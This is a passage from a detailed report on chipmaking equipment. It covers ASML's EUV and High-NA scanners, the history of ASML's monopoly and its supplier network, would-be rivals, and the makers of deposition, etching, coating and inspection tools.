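The scanner lights only a narrow strip of the mask at a time, so the mask and the wafer both move through the light to transfer the whole pattern. ASML's standard EUV optics shrink the pattern to a quarter of its size, so the mask must move four times as fast as the wafer. The wafer then moves to the next field, and the mask reverses direction. Magnets hold up the stages that carry the wafers, because the usual cushion of air would spoil the vacuum.

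ASML assumed 96 fields on a wafer when it specified an earlier EUV model. With that many fields, today's rate of 220 wafers an hour leaves 0.17 seconds per field, including wafer swaps. The machine has two wafer stages, so it can measure one wafer while exposing another. It uses the measurements to adjust the stages and mirrors for each wafer. It also has to compensate for changes in the mirrors, which absorb about a third of the light that hits them and change shape slightly as they warm.

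### The machines on sale

ASML's current machines are the NXE:3800E, with an NA of 0.33, and the High-NA EXE:5200B. In the table, wafers per hour come from ASML's *Strategic report* for 2025, and doses come from its product pages, *TWINSCAN NXE:3800E* and *TWINSCAN EXE:5200B*. The overlay figures come from van Gerven's *ASML's high-NA EUV technology is seeping into low-NA tools* and *Intel completes acceptance testing of ASML's EXE:5200B high-NA EUV scanner* (2025).

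| | NXE:3800E | EXE:5200B |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical aperture | 0.33 | 0.55 |
| Resolution | 13 nm | 8 nm |
| Wafers per hour | 220 | 175 |
| Dose for that rate | 30 mJ/cm² | 50 mJ/cm² |
| Overlay | 0.9 nm | 0.7 nm |
| Exposure field | 26 × 33 mm | 26 × 16.5 mm |
| Reported price | above $183 million | about $400 million |

The High-NA machine's lower hourly rate assumes a much higher dose. Multiplying that rate by the dose shows that the machine delivers about a third more light energy to wafers each hour. Its rate in practice is less certain. *ASML expects high-NA EUV to reach production-grade availability by year-end* (van Gerven, 2026) reports 135 wafers an hour in acceptance tests but does not give the dose.

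The High-NA price comes from Reuters' *ASML Unveils Ultra-Efficient EUV Chipmaking Lithography Tools* (2026). In 2024, TechPowerUp cited a reported price of $183 million for the older type. ASML priced the NXE:3800E above its predecessor in line with its higher output, according to Equibles' *Earnings Call Transcript*. If the $183 million applied to the predecessor and the price rose in full proportion to output, the newer machine would cost about $250 million.

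Both models use the same family of light source. Reuters puts its present power at 600 watts.

### A 1,000-watt source

In February 2026 ASML announced that it had reached 1,000 watts in tests under the conditions a customer would require. It expects machines with this power to process about 330 wafers an hour by 2030. Power would rise by two-thirds but output by only half, because more power shortens the exposure time and not the overhead.

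The new source uses 100,000 droplets a second and hits each with three laser pulses. According to Tom's Hardware's *ASML makes breakthrough in EUV chipmaking tech*, one short-wavelength pulse flattens the droplet, a second thins it out, and the carbon dioxide laser then makes the plasma. Reuters describes that droplet rate as double the current one, but van Gerven (2026), in *ASML hits 1,000 W in EUV source proof of concept*, puts the current rate at 60,000 a second. By van Gerven's figures, each droplet yields about 10 millijoules of EUV light at the scanner's entrance both before and after the change, so the gain in power would come from the higher droplet rate.

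Using more droplets per second produces more tin debris. The droplets also need space between them, because each burst of plasma can distort the next droplet before the laser reaches it. The 2017 light source kept droplets about 1.5 millimeters apart. Keeping that distance at 100,000 droplets a second would require a speed of 150 meters per second, which is above the range reported in 2017.

An ASML spokesperson told Bits&Chips, the Dutch trade magazine that van Gerven edits, that no obstacles to industrializing the source remained. heise online's *EUV Lithography* reports a more cautious statement from ASML, which called the result a research milestone and not a commercial one. The rest of the scanner still has to withstand the extra power and move its masks faster, and ASML could not confirm whether existing machines could take the upgrade. The more cautious account seems the better guide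 to when fabs will benefit. ASML sees a fairly clear path to 1,500 watts.

The advance is a setback for Substrate, Tau Systems and xLight, three companies working on other ways to make EUV light. Van Gerven argues that if power no longer limits output, these companies will have to compete on efficiency or total cost.

### Why High-NA prints half a field

A larger numerical aperture is hard to combine with a reflective mask. When the optics shrink the pattern by a factor of four, the cone of light at the mask has a quarter of the numerical aperture it has at the wafer. In a machine with a numerical aperture of 0.33, the cone at the mask spreads 4.7 degrees to each side of its center. The incoming and outgoing cones tilt 6 degrees from the perpendicular in opposite directions, so they stay apart. At 0.55, each cone would spread 7.9 degrees and the two would overlap. Tilting the light further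 would separate them, but the mask would reflect less light and its pattern would cast longer shadows.

ASML and its optics partner Zeiss instead used anamorphic optics, which shrink the pattern eightfold in the direction of the tilt and still fourfold in the other direction. The eightfold reduction limits the cone's spread to 3.9 degrees. Mask makers stretch the pattern to match, so it prints on the wafer in the right proportions.

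High-NA optics halve the area a machine can expose at once. The usable pattern on a standard 6-inch mask is 104 by 132 millimeters. Earlier EUV optics shrink it by a factor of four in both directions, which gives a field of 26 by 33 millimeters. High-NA optics shrink the longer side by a factor of eight, so the field is only 26 by 16.5 millimeters. Covering a wafer therefore takes twice as many exposures, and the mask has to move eight times as fast as the wafer during each exposure, so High-NA needed faster stages. ASML later put the faster wafer stages into the NXE:3800E.

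Stitching two exposures together to print a large AI processor also takes time. Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined* gives planned rates for the next High-NA model of 190 wafers an hour without stitching and 160 with it. A mask twice as long would restore the full field. Shilov (2026) reports in *TSMC, Samsung, and Intel shore up support with ASML* that all three chipmakers back such a mask, measuring 6 by 12 inches. ASML and TSMC aim for a pilot line by 2031 and scanners ready for production by 2033 (ASML, 2026). Until then, some of the chips that would benefit most from finer patterns will still need stitching.

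### Who has adopted High-NA

By September 2026, ten High-NA machines were running at four customers, and three more were in shipment or installation. In July, Intel became the first company to ship a high-volume processor with High-NA layers, a subset of its Panther Lake chips, according to ASML's *High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product* (2026). Intel qualified those layers on both High-NA and standard EUV machines, with matching yields, so it gains capacity and experience without yet depending on High-NA. It plans fuller use at its 14A node, due in high volume in 2028. Intel may also be moving early because it stayed with DUV while TSMC moved to EUV. Techzine's *ASML expects first High-NA EUV-based chips within a few months* (2026) partly attributes Intel's eagerness this time to that mistake.

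TSMC has no plans to use High-NA for its A13 and A12 nodes, due in 2029, and has argued that ordinary EUV is more cost-effective for now (van Gerven, 2026, *TSMC embraces high-NA EUV*). It now intends to start high-volume use of High-NA in 2030 and expects to use it for more layers as transistors for AI chips become more complex.

Both choices make sense given the available prices. Using the $250 million estimate and dividing each machine's price by its hourly output, a High-NA exposure is about twice as expensive as an ordinary one. The gap narrows if the ordinary machine also has to use the higher dose. A High-NA exposure should therefore save money when it replaces three ordinary ones, as in Intel's comparison for 14A, especially since it also saves deposition and etching. When it replaces only two, the decision is much closer. TSMC also makes many of the largest AI processors, for which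 the half-size field is a handicap.

Memory makers have less trouble with the exposure field because several DRAM dies fit inside it. SK Hynix installed a High-NA machine at its plant in Icheon, South Korea, in 2025. Samsung plans to use High-NA for DRAM by 2028, according to StorageReview's *Samsung High NA EUV DRAM set for 2028 with 12-inch photomasks*. Van Gerven says Samsung will introduce High-NA in 2030, but that date may refer to its processors.

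### The hardest parts to copy

Reuters describes the light source as the most technologically challenging part of the machine. A good laboratory can make some EUV light from tin, but a production source must combine high power with a dose error below half a percent and keep the plasma small enough for the scanner's optics to collect all its light. These demands conflict. Higher power heats and thins the hydrogen, so it protects the collector less just as more tin is flying toward it. ASML took about seven years to get from 10 watts at customers' sites to the 250 watts that made EUV practical.

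The projection mirrors may be a greater obstacle than the light source for a country that cares little about cost. A weak source slows the machine, but a government could in principle make up for that by buying more machines. More machines would not help if the mirrors were badly shaped, because the image would be blurred however long the exposure. The maker also has to measure each mirror at least as accurately as it polishes it, so a newcomer needs to develop the measuring instruments as well as the mirrors.

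Masks, stages and software are somewhat easier to develop separately, but they have to work together for months with few interruptions. Even ASML needs time to make its machines this reliable. Its High-NA machines share much of their design with the EUV platform it introduced in 2013, yet in July 2026 they were available only 84 percent of the time, against a target of 90 percent for the end of the year.

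## How ASML became the only maker of EUV machines

In the mid-2000s, the three companies promising chipmakers EUV machines were ASML and its Japanese competitors Nikon and Canon. Canon gave up in 2009 and Nikon in 2011, before anyone had a machine fit for mass production. ASML needed another eight years before products with EUV-made chips went on sale.

### Research in three regions

In 1984, Hiroo Kinoshita of the Japanese telephone company NTT began considering how to print circuits with mirrors and soft X-rays, as researchers then called extreme ultraviolet light. When he presented the first results in 1986, the audience "seemed unwilling to believe" that anyone could make an image by bending X-rays, according to *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography* (VerWey, 2024), a history for CSET. Also in 1986, AT&T's Bell Laboratories proposed similar work to the US government,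 whose reviewers replied that silicon chips would never need features as small as 100 nanometers.

Lawrence Livermore, a US national laboratory, took up Kinoshita's research and proposed a complete system in 1988. By the early 1990s Bell and another national laboratory, Sandia, had demonstrated one with a plasma light source. The researchers adopted the name "extreme ultraviolet" in 1993, partly to avoid association with an older X-ray method that was going badly.

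The US Department of Energy funded a national EUV program from 1994 but soon withdrew because of budget cuts. Intel, which had approved $200 million for its own EUV research in 1992, covered the gap and then formed a consortium, EUV LLC, with Motorola and AMD. In March 1997 the consortium signed a research agreement with three of the department's laboratories, according to a report for Congress, *Cooperative Research and Development Agreements and Semiconductor Technology* (Schacht and McLoughlin, 1998). *Industry funds DOE lithography development* (Semiconductor Digest, 1997) reported that the companies would pay $250 million over three years, the entire cost of the laboratories' EUV work. The companies received the rights to the resulting inventions, and the government kept free use of them for defense.

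Japan and Europe set up their own consortia in 1998, with direct public funding. ASML led the European one, which was smaller than the other two, together with Zeiss and Oxford Instruments. In 1997, a task force of the US industry consortium SEMATECH had ranked EUV fourth among the possible successors to DUV.

### The terms on which ASML joined

New American members could join EUV LLC for at least $5 million. Its agreement with the government required members to use the inventions in ways that supported manufacturing in the United States. Nikon and Canon led the world market for scanners, and American officials feared Japanese dominance, so they would not let the consortium license its technology to Japanese suppliers. VerWey quotes a former head of EUV LLC, who later wrote that the failure to foresee this "prevented the development of a robust competitive environment".

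Intel wanted an experienced scanner maker in the program and pushed for ASML. Some US officials objected that a foreign company would obtain technology developed with public money. Photonics Online's *ASML Joins EUV-LLC Team* (1999) reported the signed contract on June 24, 1999. In return for membership ASML promised three things, according to VerWey: to build an American factory comparable to its Dutch one, to buy 55 percent of the components of its future EUV machines from US suppliers, and to share what the European consortium learned. (Other accounts apply the 55 percent only to machines sold in the United States.)

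ASML bought Silicon Valley Group's lithography business, the last American scanner maker and a longtime supplier to Intel. It made the offer in 2000 and completed the purchase in 2001, after a US security review forced it to sell the group's Tinsley optics laboratory. The deal made ASML the world's largest lithography company, ahead of Nikon and Canon.

### Why Nikon and Canon left

Both Japanese companies had also backed other technologies. Canon worked on the older X-ray method until 2001. Nikon developed electron projection, which prints with a beam of electrons, and stopped only in 2005, when it was clear that the method would be too slow. ASML had abandoned its own electron projection venture in early 2001, for much the same reason, so it had four more years than Nikon to concentrate on EUV.

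Nikon was still a serious competitor and had evidently managed to design a scanner despite being shut out of the American license. In 2006, ASML shipped prototypes to imec and to a research college in Albany, New York. A year later, Nikon reported that its first two EUV machines would go to Intel and to a Japanese joint venture.

The long delay probably did more damage. EUV LLC had wanted a working machine "on the floor in 2004", but engineers kept extending DUV, so chipmakers could wait. The suppliers had little to sell while their costs grew. In 2001 they quoted prices of $15 million to $20 million for an EUV machine, and by 2010 ASML's first preproduction system cost $120 million. One conference speaker predicted in 2005 that nobody would ever print a wafer for profit with EUV. VerWey attributes Nikon's exit to the rising cost of development. The decision was understandable, given that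 the light source in the machine ASML released in 2010 delivered one watt, according to ASML's *Our business strategy*.

### What chipmakers paid for in 2012

When ASML was the only developer left, its three largest customers agreed to buy shares in the company and to pay for research over five years. The figures come from ASML's announcements about Intel (ASML (2012), July 9), TSMC (ASML (2012), August 5) and Samsung (ASML (2012), August 27). Intel's payment for shares is the total paid by all three customers minus the payments by TSMC and Samsung.

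| Investor | Research funding | Payment for shares | Stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel | €829 million | about €2.51 billion | 15% |
| TSMC | €276 million | €838 million | 5% |
| Samsung | €276 million | €503 million | 3% |
| Total | €1.38 billion | €3.85 billion | 23% |

VerWey describes ASML at this time as short of cash and puts the three commitments at $6 billion. That total makes sense only if it includes the money paid for shares, and ASML planned to return all of that money to its other shareholders, which a company short of cash is unlikely to do. ASML assigned €553 million of Intel's research money to machines for 450-millimeter wafers, a size the industry never adopted, and only €277 million to EUV.

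The program still reduced ASML's risk, because Intel also committed to advance orders for EUV machines. The investors gained little control, since their shares normally carried no votes. ASML's chief executive promised that every chipmaker would have access to the results.

### Buying Cymer and part of Zeiss

The light source was delaying the rest of the EUV project. In October 2012, customers' machines were running at up to 11 watts and seven wafers an hour. ASML's target for chip production in 2014 was 105 watts and 69 wafers an hour. ASML (2012) published these figures on October 17 along with an agreement to buy Cymer, the San Diego company developing the light source, for €1.95 billion in cash and shares.

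ASML's purchase of Cymer needed clearance from several governments, including the US committee that reviews foreign investments for security risks, and was completed on May 30, 2013 (ASML, 2013). Owning Cymer let ASML put its own engineers and money into the light source, but Samsung and TSMC did not ship products made with EUV until 2019, five years after ASML's target date.

On November 3, 2016, ASML agreed to pay €1 billion for 24.9 percent of Carl Zeiss SMT, the Zeiss subsidiary that makes its optics (ASML 2016). It also promised about €220 million for research and €540 million for equipment and other supply-chain investments over six years, mainly to develop High-NA optics for the next generation of EUV machines.

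Germany's competition authority approved the stake in January 2017, reasoning that the two companies did not compete with each other and that large chipmakers had enough buying power to restrain them (Bundeskartellamt, 2017). The buying-power argument looks weaker for EUV, where those chipmakers had no other supplier. South Korea and China also cleared the deal, according to ASML (2017).

### The supplier network

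In 2025 ASML had 5,100 suppliers, which provided about 80 percent of its materials and components by value. No detailed list of them is public, but VerWey compiled the known suppliers for EUV. Some make parts of the scanner, while others sell masks, resist or related machines to the fabs that use it.

| Item | Known suppliers |
|---|---|
| Mirrors | Zeiss (Germany), Berliner Glas (Germany, owned by ASML) |
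| Lasers for the light source | Trumpf (Germany), Cymer (US, owned by ASML) |
| Vessel for the light source | VDL (Netherlands) |
| Wafer handling inside the scanner | VDL, Berliner Glas |
| Pellicles | ASML, Teledyne DALSA (Canada), S&S Tech (South Korea) |
| Blank masks | AGC and Hoya (Japan) |
| Mask inspection | Lasertec and NuFlare (Japan), KLA and ASML's HMI (US) |
| Photoresist | JSR, Shin-Etsu and Tokyo Ohka Kogyo (Japan), and several US firms |

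A rival could design its scanner for the masks and resists that fabs already buy, but the optics and light source are much harder to obtain. VerWey writes that Zeiss supplies all the optics for ASML's EUV machines, and Trumpf's lasers were critical to making the source powerful enough. VDL is the only company listed for the source vessel, but that doesn't prove that no one else could make it.

ASML's annual report lists its dependence on single-source suppliers among its main risks. According to the commentary site longform.social, ASML also concludes in the report that second sources for EUV components would be uneconomic, and it had €1.9 billion in loans outstanding to Zeiss at the end of 2025 to help Zeiss expand. The 2016 announcement mentions no exclusive right to Zeiss's optics, but a competitor would have to order its mirrors from a company that ASML partly owns and finances, and whose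 capacity limits ASML's own output.

ASML has to consider US law as well as Dutch law when it exports, because US rules can apply to a machine built abroad if it contains certain American components or depends on American technology. Cymer develops the EUV light source in San Diego. ASML could not easily avoid the US rules by changing suppliers, because moving the source's development out of the United States would mean rebuilding a team that took many years to make it work.

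### Why no rival has appeared since

Patents only partly explain why ASML has no competitors in EUV. Nikon had valuable patents and sued ASML in 2001. ASML and Zeiss together paid $145 million to settle in 2004, but Nikon still left the EUV business. A patent normally lasts 20 years, so most patents from the 1990s research have expired, yet no new competitor has appeared. Newer patents may well block particular designs, but they cannot be the only obstacle for a country willing to ignore them.

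Much of the basic science is public too, because researchers described EUV's development in journals and conference papers for decades. Practical knowledge, such as how to align a mirror or trace a fault in a machine with 100,000 parts, is harder to get. ASML says engineers with the necessary skills are scarce, usually cannot be hired from other industries and take longer to train as the machines grow more complex. Its suppliers have the same problem. This knowledge can leak when people change jobs, and ASML acknowledges that both outsiders and employees have stolen its intellectual property. But a rival would need to recruit experienced people in optics, lasers, vacuum systems and several other fields at once.

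Capital was decisive for Nikon, which faced years more spending with no certainty of a product, but it explains less about why ASML has remained the only maker since. ASML spent €4.7 billion on research and development across all its products in 2025, which a large government or technology company could match. Government spending has also failed before. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, estimated that it had spent $1 billion on advanced lithography by 2005, but by then the United States no longer had a scanner maker. A private investor would have to fund perhaps a decade of work and then compete on price with a company that has already recovered much of its cost.

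The customers' investments came too late to explain how ASML won, because Nikon had left the year before. Chipmakers had good reason to want two suppliers, and Intel bought $90 million of Nikon's bonds in 2003 partly to keep it in the race. Now that chipmakers have only one supplier, their plans increasingly depend on its designs. Intel, Samsung and TSMC, for example, all back larger High-NA masks, which could raise output by 40 percent, according to Ars Technica's *Top chipmakers embrace ASML’s $400M machines, agree to crucial chipmaking change* (2026). A newcomer would have to fit its scanner to that format or persuade chipmakers to pay for another.

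Of ASML's advantages, experience with machines in use seems the hardest to buy. By October 2012 its six preproduction machines had exposed 23,000 wafers at customers' sites. Its High-NA machines had processed more than 400,000 wafers by the end of 2025 and, according to ASML (2026), more than a million by September 2026. Each fault that customers find can help ASML improve the next machine. A competitor can't collect comparable data until a fab agrees to run its machine, and few fabs would risk valuable wafers on a machine without a track record.

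This advantage is weaker where ASML cannot sell. A Chinese fab might accept a slow, unreliable domestic machine because it has no better choice, and the machine's maker would learn from its use. Chipmakers that can buy from ASML have far less reason to give a newcomer that chance.

### Other ways to print

Canon is now pursuing advanced chips with nanoimprint, which stamps the circuit pattern into the resist on the wafer, and put a machine on the market in October 2023. Khan and colleagues raised doubts about the method's yield and defects in 2021. Because the template touches the resist, a stray particle can damage the template and spoil later prints as well. A chipmaker's yield data over many thousands of wafers would be much better evidence than fine lines from a demonstration, which would not settle these doubts.

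Substrate, a San Francisco startup, uses a particle accelerator to make X-rays for lithography. When it announced its plans in October 2025, it released images of printed features about 12 nanometers wide. The images are evidence of resolution, but they did not show that Substrate could align dozens of layers or print wafers quickly with few defects. Earlier X-ray methods had also promised high resolution, but IBM and NTT gave up on theirs because they could not solve problems with the masks. Nikon's electron projection failed because it was too slow.

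Inversion Semiconductor, also in San Francisco, is at a much earlier stage. It plans to heat a gas with a powerful laser and make electrons in the resulting plasma emit light close to X-rays. It hopes this will make chip production 15 times faster, according to 凤凰网's *造芯片快15倍！美国初创公司要用X射线挑战ASML* (2026), a post on a Chinese news portal. The company has raised $500,000 from investors and shares a $750,000 US government award with Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. ASML spends more than these two sums combined on research every three hours. Inversion expects to need several years to build a test scanner, and its laser is still about 30 meters long.

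A Russian startup has built and tested one component of a lithography machine, a multicathode, and hopes to have a prototype of the machine within three years, according to TechRadar's *Russia's new lithograph could arrive already behind the rest of the world* (August 2026).

xLight, a Californian company chaired by the former Intel chief Pat Gelsinger, has more backing and a narrower aim. It wants to replace the light source and keep the rest of ASML's machine, according to insideHPC's *Taking on ASML* (2025). Its source would be a free-electron laser. An accelerator brings electrons close to the speed of light and sends them between rows of magnets that make them swing from side to side and emit light. The light gathers the electrons into bunches that emit in step, which makes the beam far stronger. 华尔街见闻's *马斯克，要颠覆EUV光刻机？*, an article on a Chinese financial site, explains the method and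 names the accelerator's size, its cost and stable operation as the main obstacles.

Changing the electrons' energy or the magnets changes the wavelength, and xLight says it could go as low as 2 nanometers (Dina, 2026, *xLight EUV bet*). ASML's current mirrors could not reflect such light, so using it would require new mirrors and masks, and probably new resists. The shortage of photons would also get worse, because each one would carry almost seven times as much energy as an EUV photon.

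xLight's nearer plan keeps the present wavelength. In December 2025 the US Commerce Department signed a non-binding letter offering up to $150 million in exchange for shares, according to NIST, the department's standards institute. The money would pay for a prototype in Albany, which xLight intends to use with current EUV scanners from 2028. In June 2026 the company was in talks to raise another $350 million. Liang (2026), in *xLight bets on EUV light source, eyes ASML deal*, describes its ambition to supply light as a utility. That could spread the cost of one accelerator over several scanners, but a breakdown could then stop them all.

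ASML has shown little interest in replacing its plasma light source with an accelerator. Once the plasma source reaches 1,000 watts in production, stage speed and resist sensitivity would limit output more than the light would, according to Bits&Chips' *xLight gets federal boost for EUV source*. *ASML snubs Elon Musk-backed particle accelerator chipmaking tech* (Shilov, 2026) reports that ASML again chose plasma over accelerators in September 2026. ASML has an interest in defending a technology it owns, but xLight has yet to show that an accelerator can run a scanner more cheaply or reliably. Even if xLight succeeds in Albany, fabs will still have to buy the scanner from ASML.

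## Who makes the deposition, etching and inspection tools

ASML's revenue of $27.5 billion was about a fifth of the $136.2 billion market for chip manufacturing equipment in 2025, according to TechInsights. The next four companies by revenue are Applied Materials, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron and KLA. Tokyo Electron is Japanese, and the other three are based in California. Applied Materials sells machines for almost every step except printing the pattern. Lam specializes in etching and deposition, and KLA in inspection. Tokyo Electron sells machines for deposition, resist coating, etching and cleaning, and The Worldfolio calls it the only company to cover all four.

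KLA's *Q4 FY2026 · Earnings Call Transcript* (2026) puts spending on wafer equipment at about $120 billion in 2025 and a little over $150 billion in 2026, with roughly $190 billion likely in 2027. Chipmakers are building more fabs, and each advanced wafer needs more processing than it used to.

### More films and cuts per transistor

In a transistor, a gate switches the current in a strip of silicon called the channel. Down to the 3 nm node, most advanced processors used FinFETs, in which the channel is an upright fin and the gate covers three of its sides. Current can still leak through the part the gate does not touch, and the leak gets worse as the transistor shrinks. Gate-all-around (GAA) transistors, which TSMC adopted at 2 nm and Intel at 18A, divide the channel into thin, horizontal, stacked sheets and surround each one with the gate.

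A scanner prints patterns from above, so it cannot shape the space between two stacked sheets. The fab makes that space by deposition and etching. In simplified form:

1. An epitaxy machine grows alternating crystal layers of silicon and silicon-germanium, each several nanometers thick.
2. The fab prints narrow strips and etches down through the stack.
3. A sideways etch trims the ends of the silicon-germanium layers, and a deposition tool fills the notches with insulator.
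4. Epitaxy adds the source and drain, the two ends between which the current flows.
5. Another sideways etch removes the rest of the silicon-germanium and leaves the silicon sheets hanging between source and drain.
6. Atomic layer deposition coats every sheet, top and bottom, with an insulator and then with the metals of the gate.

The thickness of the sheets depends on the epitaxy machine, and the gap between them depends partly on how well the etch removes one material without removing the other. A better scanner would not improve the thickness or the gap.

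The Dutch company ASM International specializes in atomic layer deposition and epitaxy. In September ASM (2025) estimated that the move from 3 nm FinFETs to the first GAA generation raised potential sales of its kinds of machine by $400 million for every 100,000 wafers of monthly capacity. It expects the 1.4 nm generation to add another $450 million to $500 million. ASM has a commercial interest in such forecasts, and in the same announcement it lowered its outlook for late 2025 because leading-edge demand was weaker than expected. Customers may well buy later than ASM hopes, but they cannot build GAA transistors without the extra deposition steps.

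High-bandwidth memory adds steps too. To run wires vertically through a DRAM die, the fab etches deep, narrow holes into the silicon, lines them with an insulator and a thin metal barrier, fills them with copper and polishes off the excess. It then thins the wafer from the back until the copper shows.

ASM also expects DRAM makers to move from a memory cell with an area of 6F² to one of 4F², where F is the smallest feature size. The new cell takes up a third less area because its transistor stands upright. ASM estimates that this and related changes will add $400 million to $450 million to its potential sales per 100,000 wafers a month. In October ASM (2025) reported winning orders for several layers in the DRAM that goes into HBM, including some layers that set the voltage at which a transistor switches.

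TrendForce cites Hiromitsu Kambara, who heads a Tokyo Electron subsidiary, as saying that more stacked layers require more rounds of deposition and etching, and so more machines. If wafers go through a type of machine twice as often, a fab needs twice as many of those machines for the same output.

### Deposition

According to CSET, American firms had 61 percent of deposition tool sales in 2024, Japanese firms 15 percent and Dutch firms 11 percent. Deposition includes several methods that cannot easily replace one another.

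In chemical vapor deposition (CVD), gases react at the wafer's surface and leave a solid film, often an insulator. US firms had 78 percent of this market. Physical vapor deposition (PVD) is used mainly for metals. Charged atoms from a plasma knock metal atoms off a solid block, and the metal settles on the wafer. US firms, chiefly Applied Materials, had 86 percent of the PVD market.

The metal atoms in a PVD chamber travel in nearly straight lines, so they miss the underside of a GAA sheet. CVD gases can reach it, but the film tends to grow faster near an opening than deep inside. Atomic layer deposition (ALD) avoids this uneven growth because each layer stops growing by itself. The machine lets in a gas whose molecules stick to the bare surface but not to each other, so they form a single layer however long the gas stays. After a pump clears the leftover gas, a second gas reacts with that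 layer to form the film, and the pump runs again. Each cycle adds roughly a tenth of a nanometer, so a film 2 nanometers thick takes about 20 cycles.

ASM had more than 55 percent of the ALD market in 2024, according to Quartr's *ASM International (ASM) Investor Day 2025 summary* (2025). ASM estimates that sales of single-wafer ALD machines were $3.0 billion that year and will reach $5.1 billion to $6.1 billion by 2030. Tokyo Electron, Lam and Applied Materials also sell ALD machines.

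Epitaxy is especially demanding because the new atoms have to continue the crystal beneath them, and a flaw in one layer can carry into the layers above. The market for epitaxy tools was only $1.5 billion in 2024. ASM had a quarter of it, and Applied Materials has long been the leader.

Atomic layer deposition (ALD) tools are probably harder to copy than physical vapor deposition (PVD) tools, although PVD looks like the tighter chokepoint by market share. Chinese firms had about 10 percent of PVD sales in 2024 but less than 1 percent of ALD sales. ALD toolmakers have to find the right gases, temperature and timing for each new film, and a fab then has to test the film in working transistors.

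### Plasma etching

A plasma etcher fills a chamber with gas at low pressure and uses radio waves to turn it into plasma. Reactive fragments of the gas attack the film chemically, while an electric field drives ions straight down onto the wafer. The reaction runs fastest where the ions strike, so a hole deepens much faster than it widens. For the sideways cuts in a GAA transistor, engineers keep the ions away and use a chemistry that dissolves silicon-germanium much faster than silicon.

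Dry etching tools were an $18.5 billion market in 2024, according to CSET. US firms had 59 percent and Japanese firms 29 percent. Tokyo Electron's share was 23 percent in 2025, down almost a percentage point, according to Envalith's *Tokyo Electron Limited Full-Year Earnings Call Flash Report* (2026), which Tokyo Electron commissioned.

A fab has less choice at any one step than these totals imply. In Lin's older figures, Lam and Applied Materials made 84 percent of the tools that etch conductors, and Tokyo Electron made 60 percent of those that etch insulators. Envalith puts Tokyo Electron's share of "isotropic" etching, which cuts equally in all directions, at 100 percent for GAA transistors. Lam launched its own machines for this kind of selective etching in 2022, so the figure probably describes a narrowly defined step for which customers have so far preferred Tokyo Electron. Once a fab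 has qualified a machine for a step, replacing it means developing a new recipe and proving the yield again, so few fabs will do it mid-production without a strong reason.

A new generation of chips gives other toolmakers a chance to gain market share. Envalith's *Tokyo Electron Interview Report* (2026) lists etching at very low temperatures as one such chance for Tokyo Electron. China Electronics News reports that this method etches deep holes 2.5 times as fast and uses 43 percent less electricity.

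### Resist coating and developing

Tokyo Electron dominates resist tracks almost as completely as ASML dominates EUV scanners. It had 91 percent of the whole track market in 2025, according to Envalith, and 100 percent of the market for EUV tracks in 2024, according to China Electronics News. Its main rival is Screen, of Kyoto.

A track coats and develops the wafer, and also bakes it twice. The first bake drives off the resist's solvent. The second follows the exposure, because in most resists the light only starts the chemical change and heat completes it. A slightly uneven second bake changes line widths. EUV also requires very thin films, in which a small bubble or speck can ruin a feature. DRAM makers are using more EUV, and logic makers are starting to use several EUV exposures on one layer, so wafers pass through tracks more often. Tokyo Electron expects its track sales to grow by more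 than 50 percent in the fiscal year that ends in March 2027.

The track usually connects directly to the scanner, so a fault in it can stop a machine that costs more than $180 million. This makes fabs reluctant to try an unfamiliar make. Tokyo Electron has also had early access to new scanners. AEI's *Tokyo Electron to Introduce Coater/Developer in imec-ASML EUV Lab* describes the company's plan to attach a track to ASML's first High-NA machine.

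A track is still easier to replace than a scanner. *Enhancing Sustainability in Semiconductor Manufacturing* (SCREEN Semiconductor Solutions, 2025) describes a trial in which the company's DT-3000 track coated and developed wafers for an ASML EUV scanner. The trial was about saving electricity and does not prove that the track is ready for mass production, but Screen evidently has a machine that can handle EUV resist. Lam is trying to replace spin coating by depositing resist from a gas. SemiAnalysis called the contest over these steps a multibillion-dollar battle. If Tokyo Electron stopped selling tracks, fabs would lose time but would have an alternative. A Japanese export ban would be much worse, because it would cover Screen too.

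### Implantation, cleaning and polishing

An ion implanter turns atoms such as boron or phosphorus into ions, sorts them with a magnet and accelerates them into the wafer. The impacts damage the wafer's crystal, so a rapid thermal processing tool repairs it by heating the wafer for a few seconds or less. Lin names the United States as the primary supplier of implanters. The best-known makers are Applied Materials and Axcelis. Advanced processors add less demand for implanters than for other classes of tool, because epitaxy can introduce many of the same atoms while it grows the source and drain. *Applied Materials Lost Share Across Key Semiconductor Equipment Markets in 2025* (Castellano, 2026) describes the implanter market as mature, with stable competition.

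Lin also credits US firms with a 90 percent share of rapid thermal processing but counts Mattson Technology among them. CSET classifies Mattson as Chinese because the state-backed investor Beijing E-Town bought it in 2016, although Mattson is still based in the United States. A government that relied only on the 90 percent figure would miss that one of the few makers already has a Chinese owner. Yole Group's *Status of the Wafer Fab Equipment Industry 2026* reports more generally that toolmakers' headquarters, factories and customers follow different geographic patterns.

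Cleaning gets harder as structures become taller and thinner, because a drying liquid can pull neighboring lines together until they collapse. In Lin's figures, Screen and Tokyo Electron together had 72 percent of the market for wet etching and cleaning tools, and Lam had 16 percent. Lin dated the data to around 2021, but Emerging Technology Observatory's *Updated Supply Chain Explorer for Advanced Semiconductors* dates it to 2019, so these shares are only a rough guide to the present market.

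Polishing machines press each wafer against a rotating pad with an abrasive liquid, and they do this dozens of times during production. US firms had 60 percent of sales in 2024, and Applied Materials was well ahead of its competitors. Castellano calls polishing the new strategic center of wafer fabrication, and newer ways of stacking chips should increase demand because they need extremely flat surfaces. That makes polishers more important but not much harder to build, and Chinese firms have gained ground faster here than in most other classes of equipment.

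### Wafer inspection and measurement

An inspection machine scans the wafer with light or electrons and compares each die with its neighbors. Software then separates defects from harmless differences. Metrology machines measure line widths, film thickness and overlay. None of these machines changes the wafer, so a fab could in principle make chips without them, but it would learn that a step was going wrong only when finished chips failed, perhaps months later.

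Castellano (2026), in *KLA Is Gaining Share as AI Chip Complexity Drives Up Yield Costs*, puts the cost of a TSMC wafer at about $21,760 at the 3 nm node and $13,540 at 5 nm. If a fab starts 100,000 of the 3 nm wafers a month and divides one step evenly among ten machines, each machine handles about 330 wafers a day. If one machine starts to ruin wafers and nobody notices for a day, the fab loses about $7 million worth of wafers.

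A missed defect costs even more in HBM, because one bad die can spoil a whole stack. If 99 percent of the dies are good, the chance that all the dies in a stack of 12 are good is

0.99¹² ≈ 89 percent

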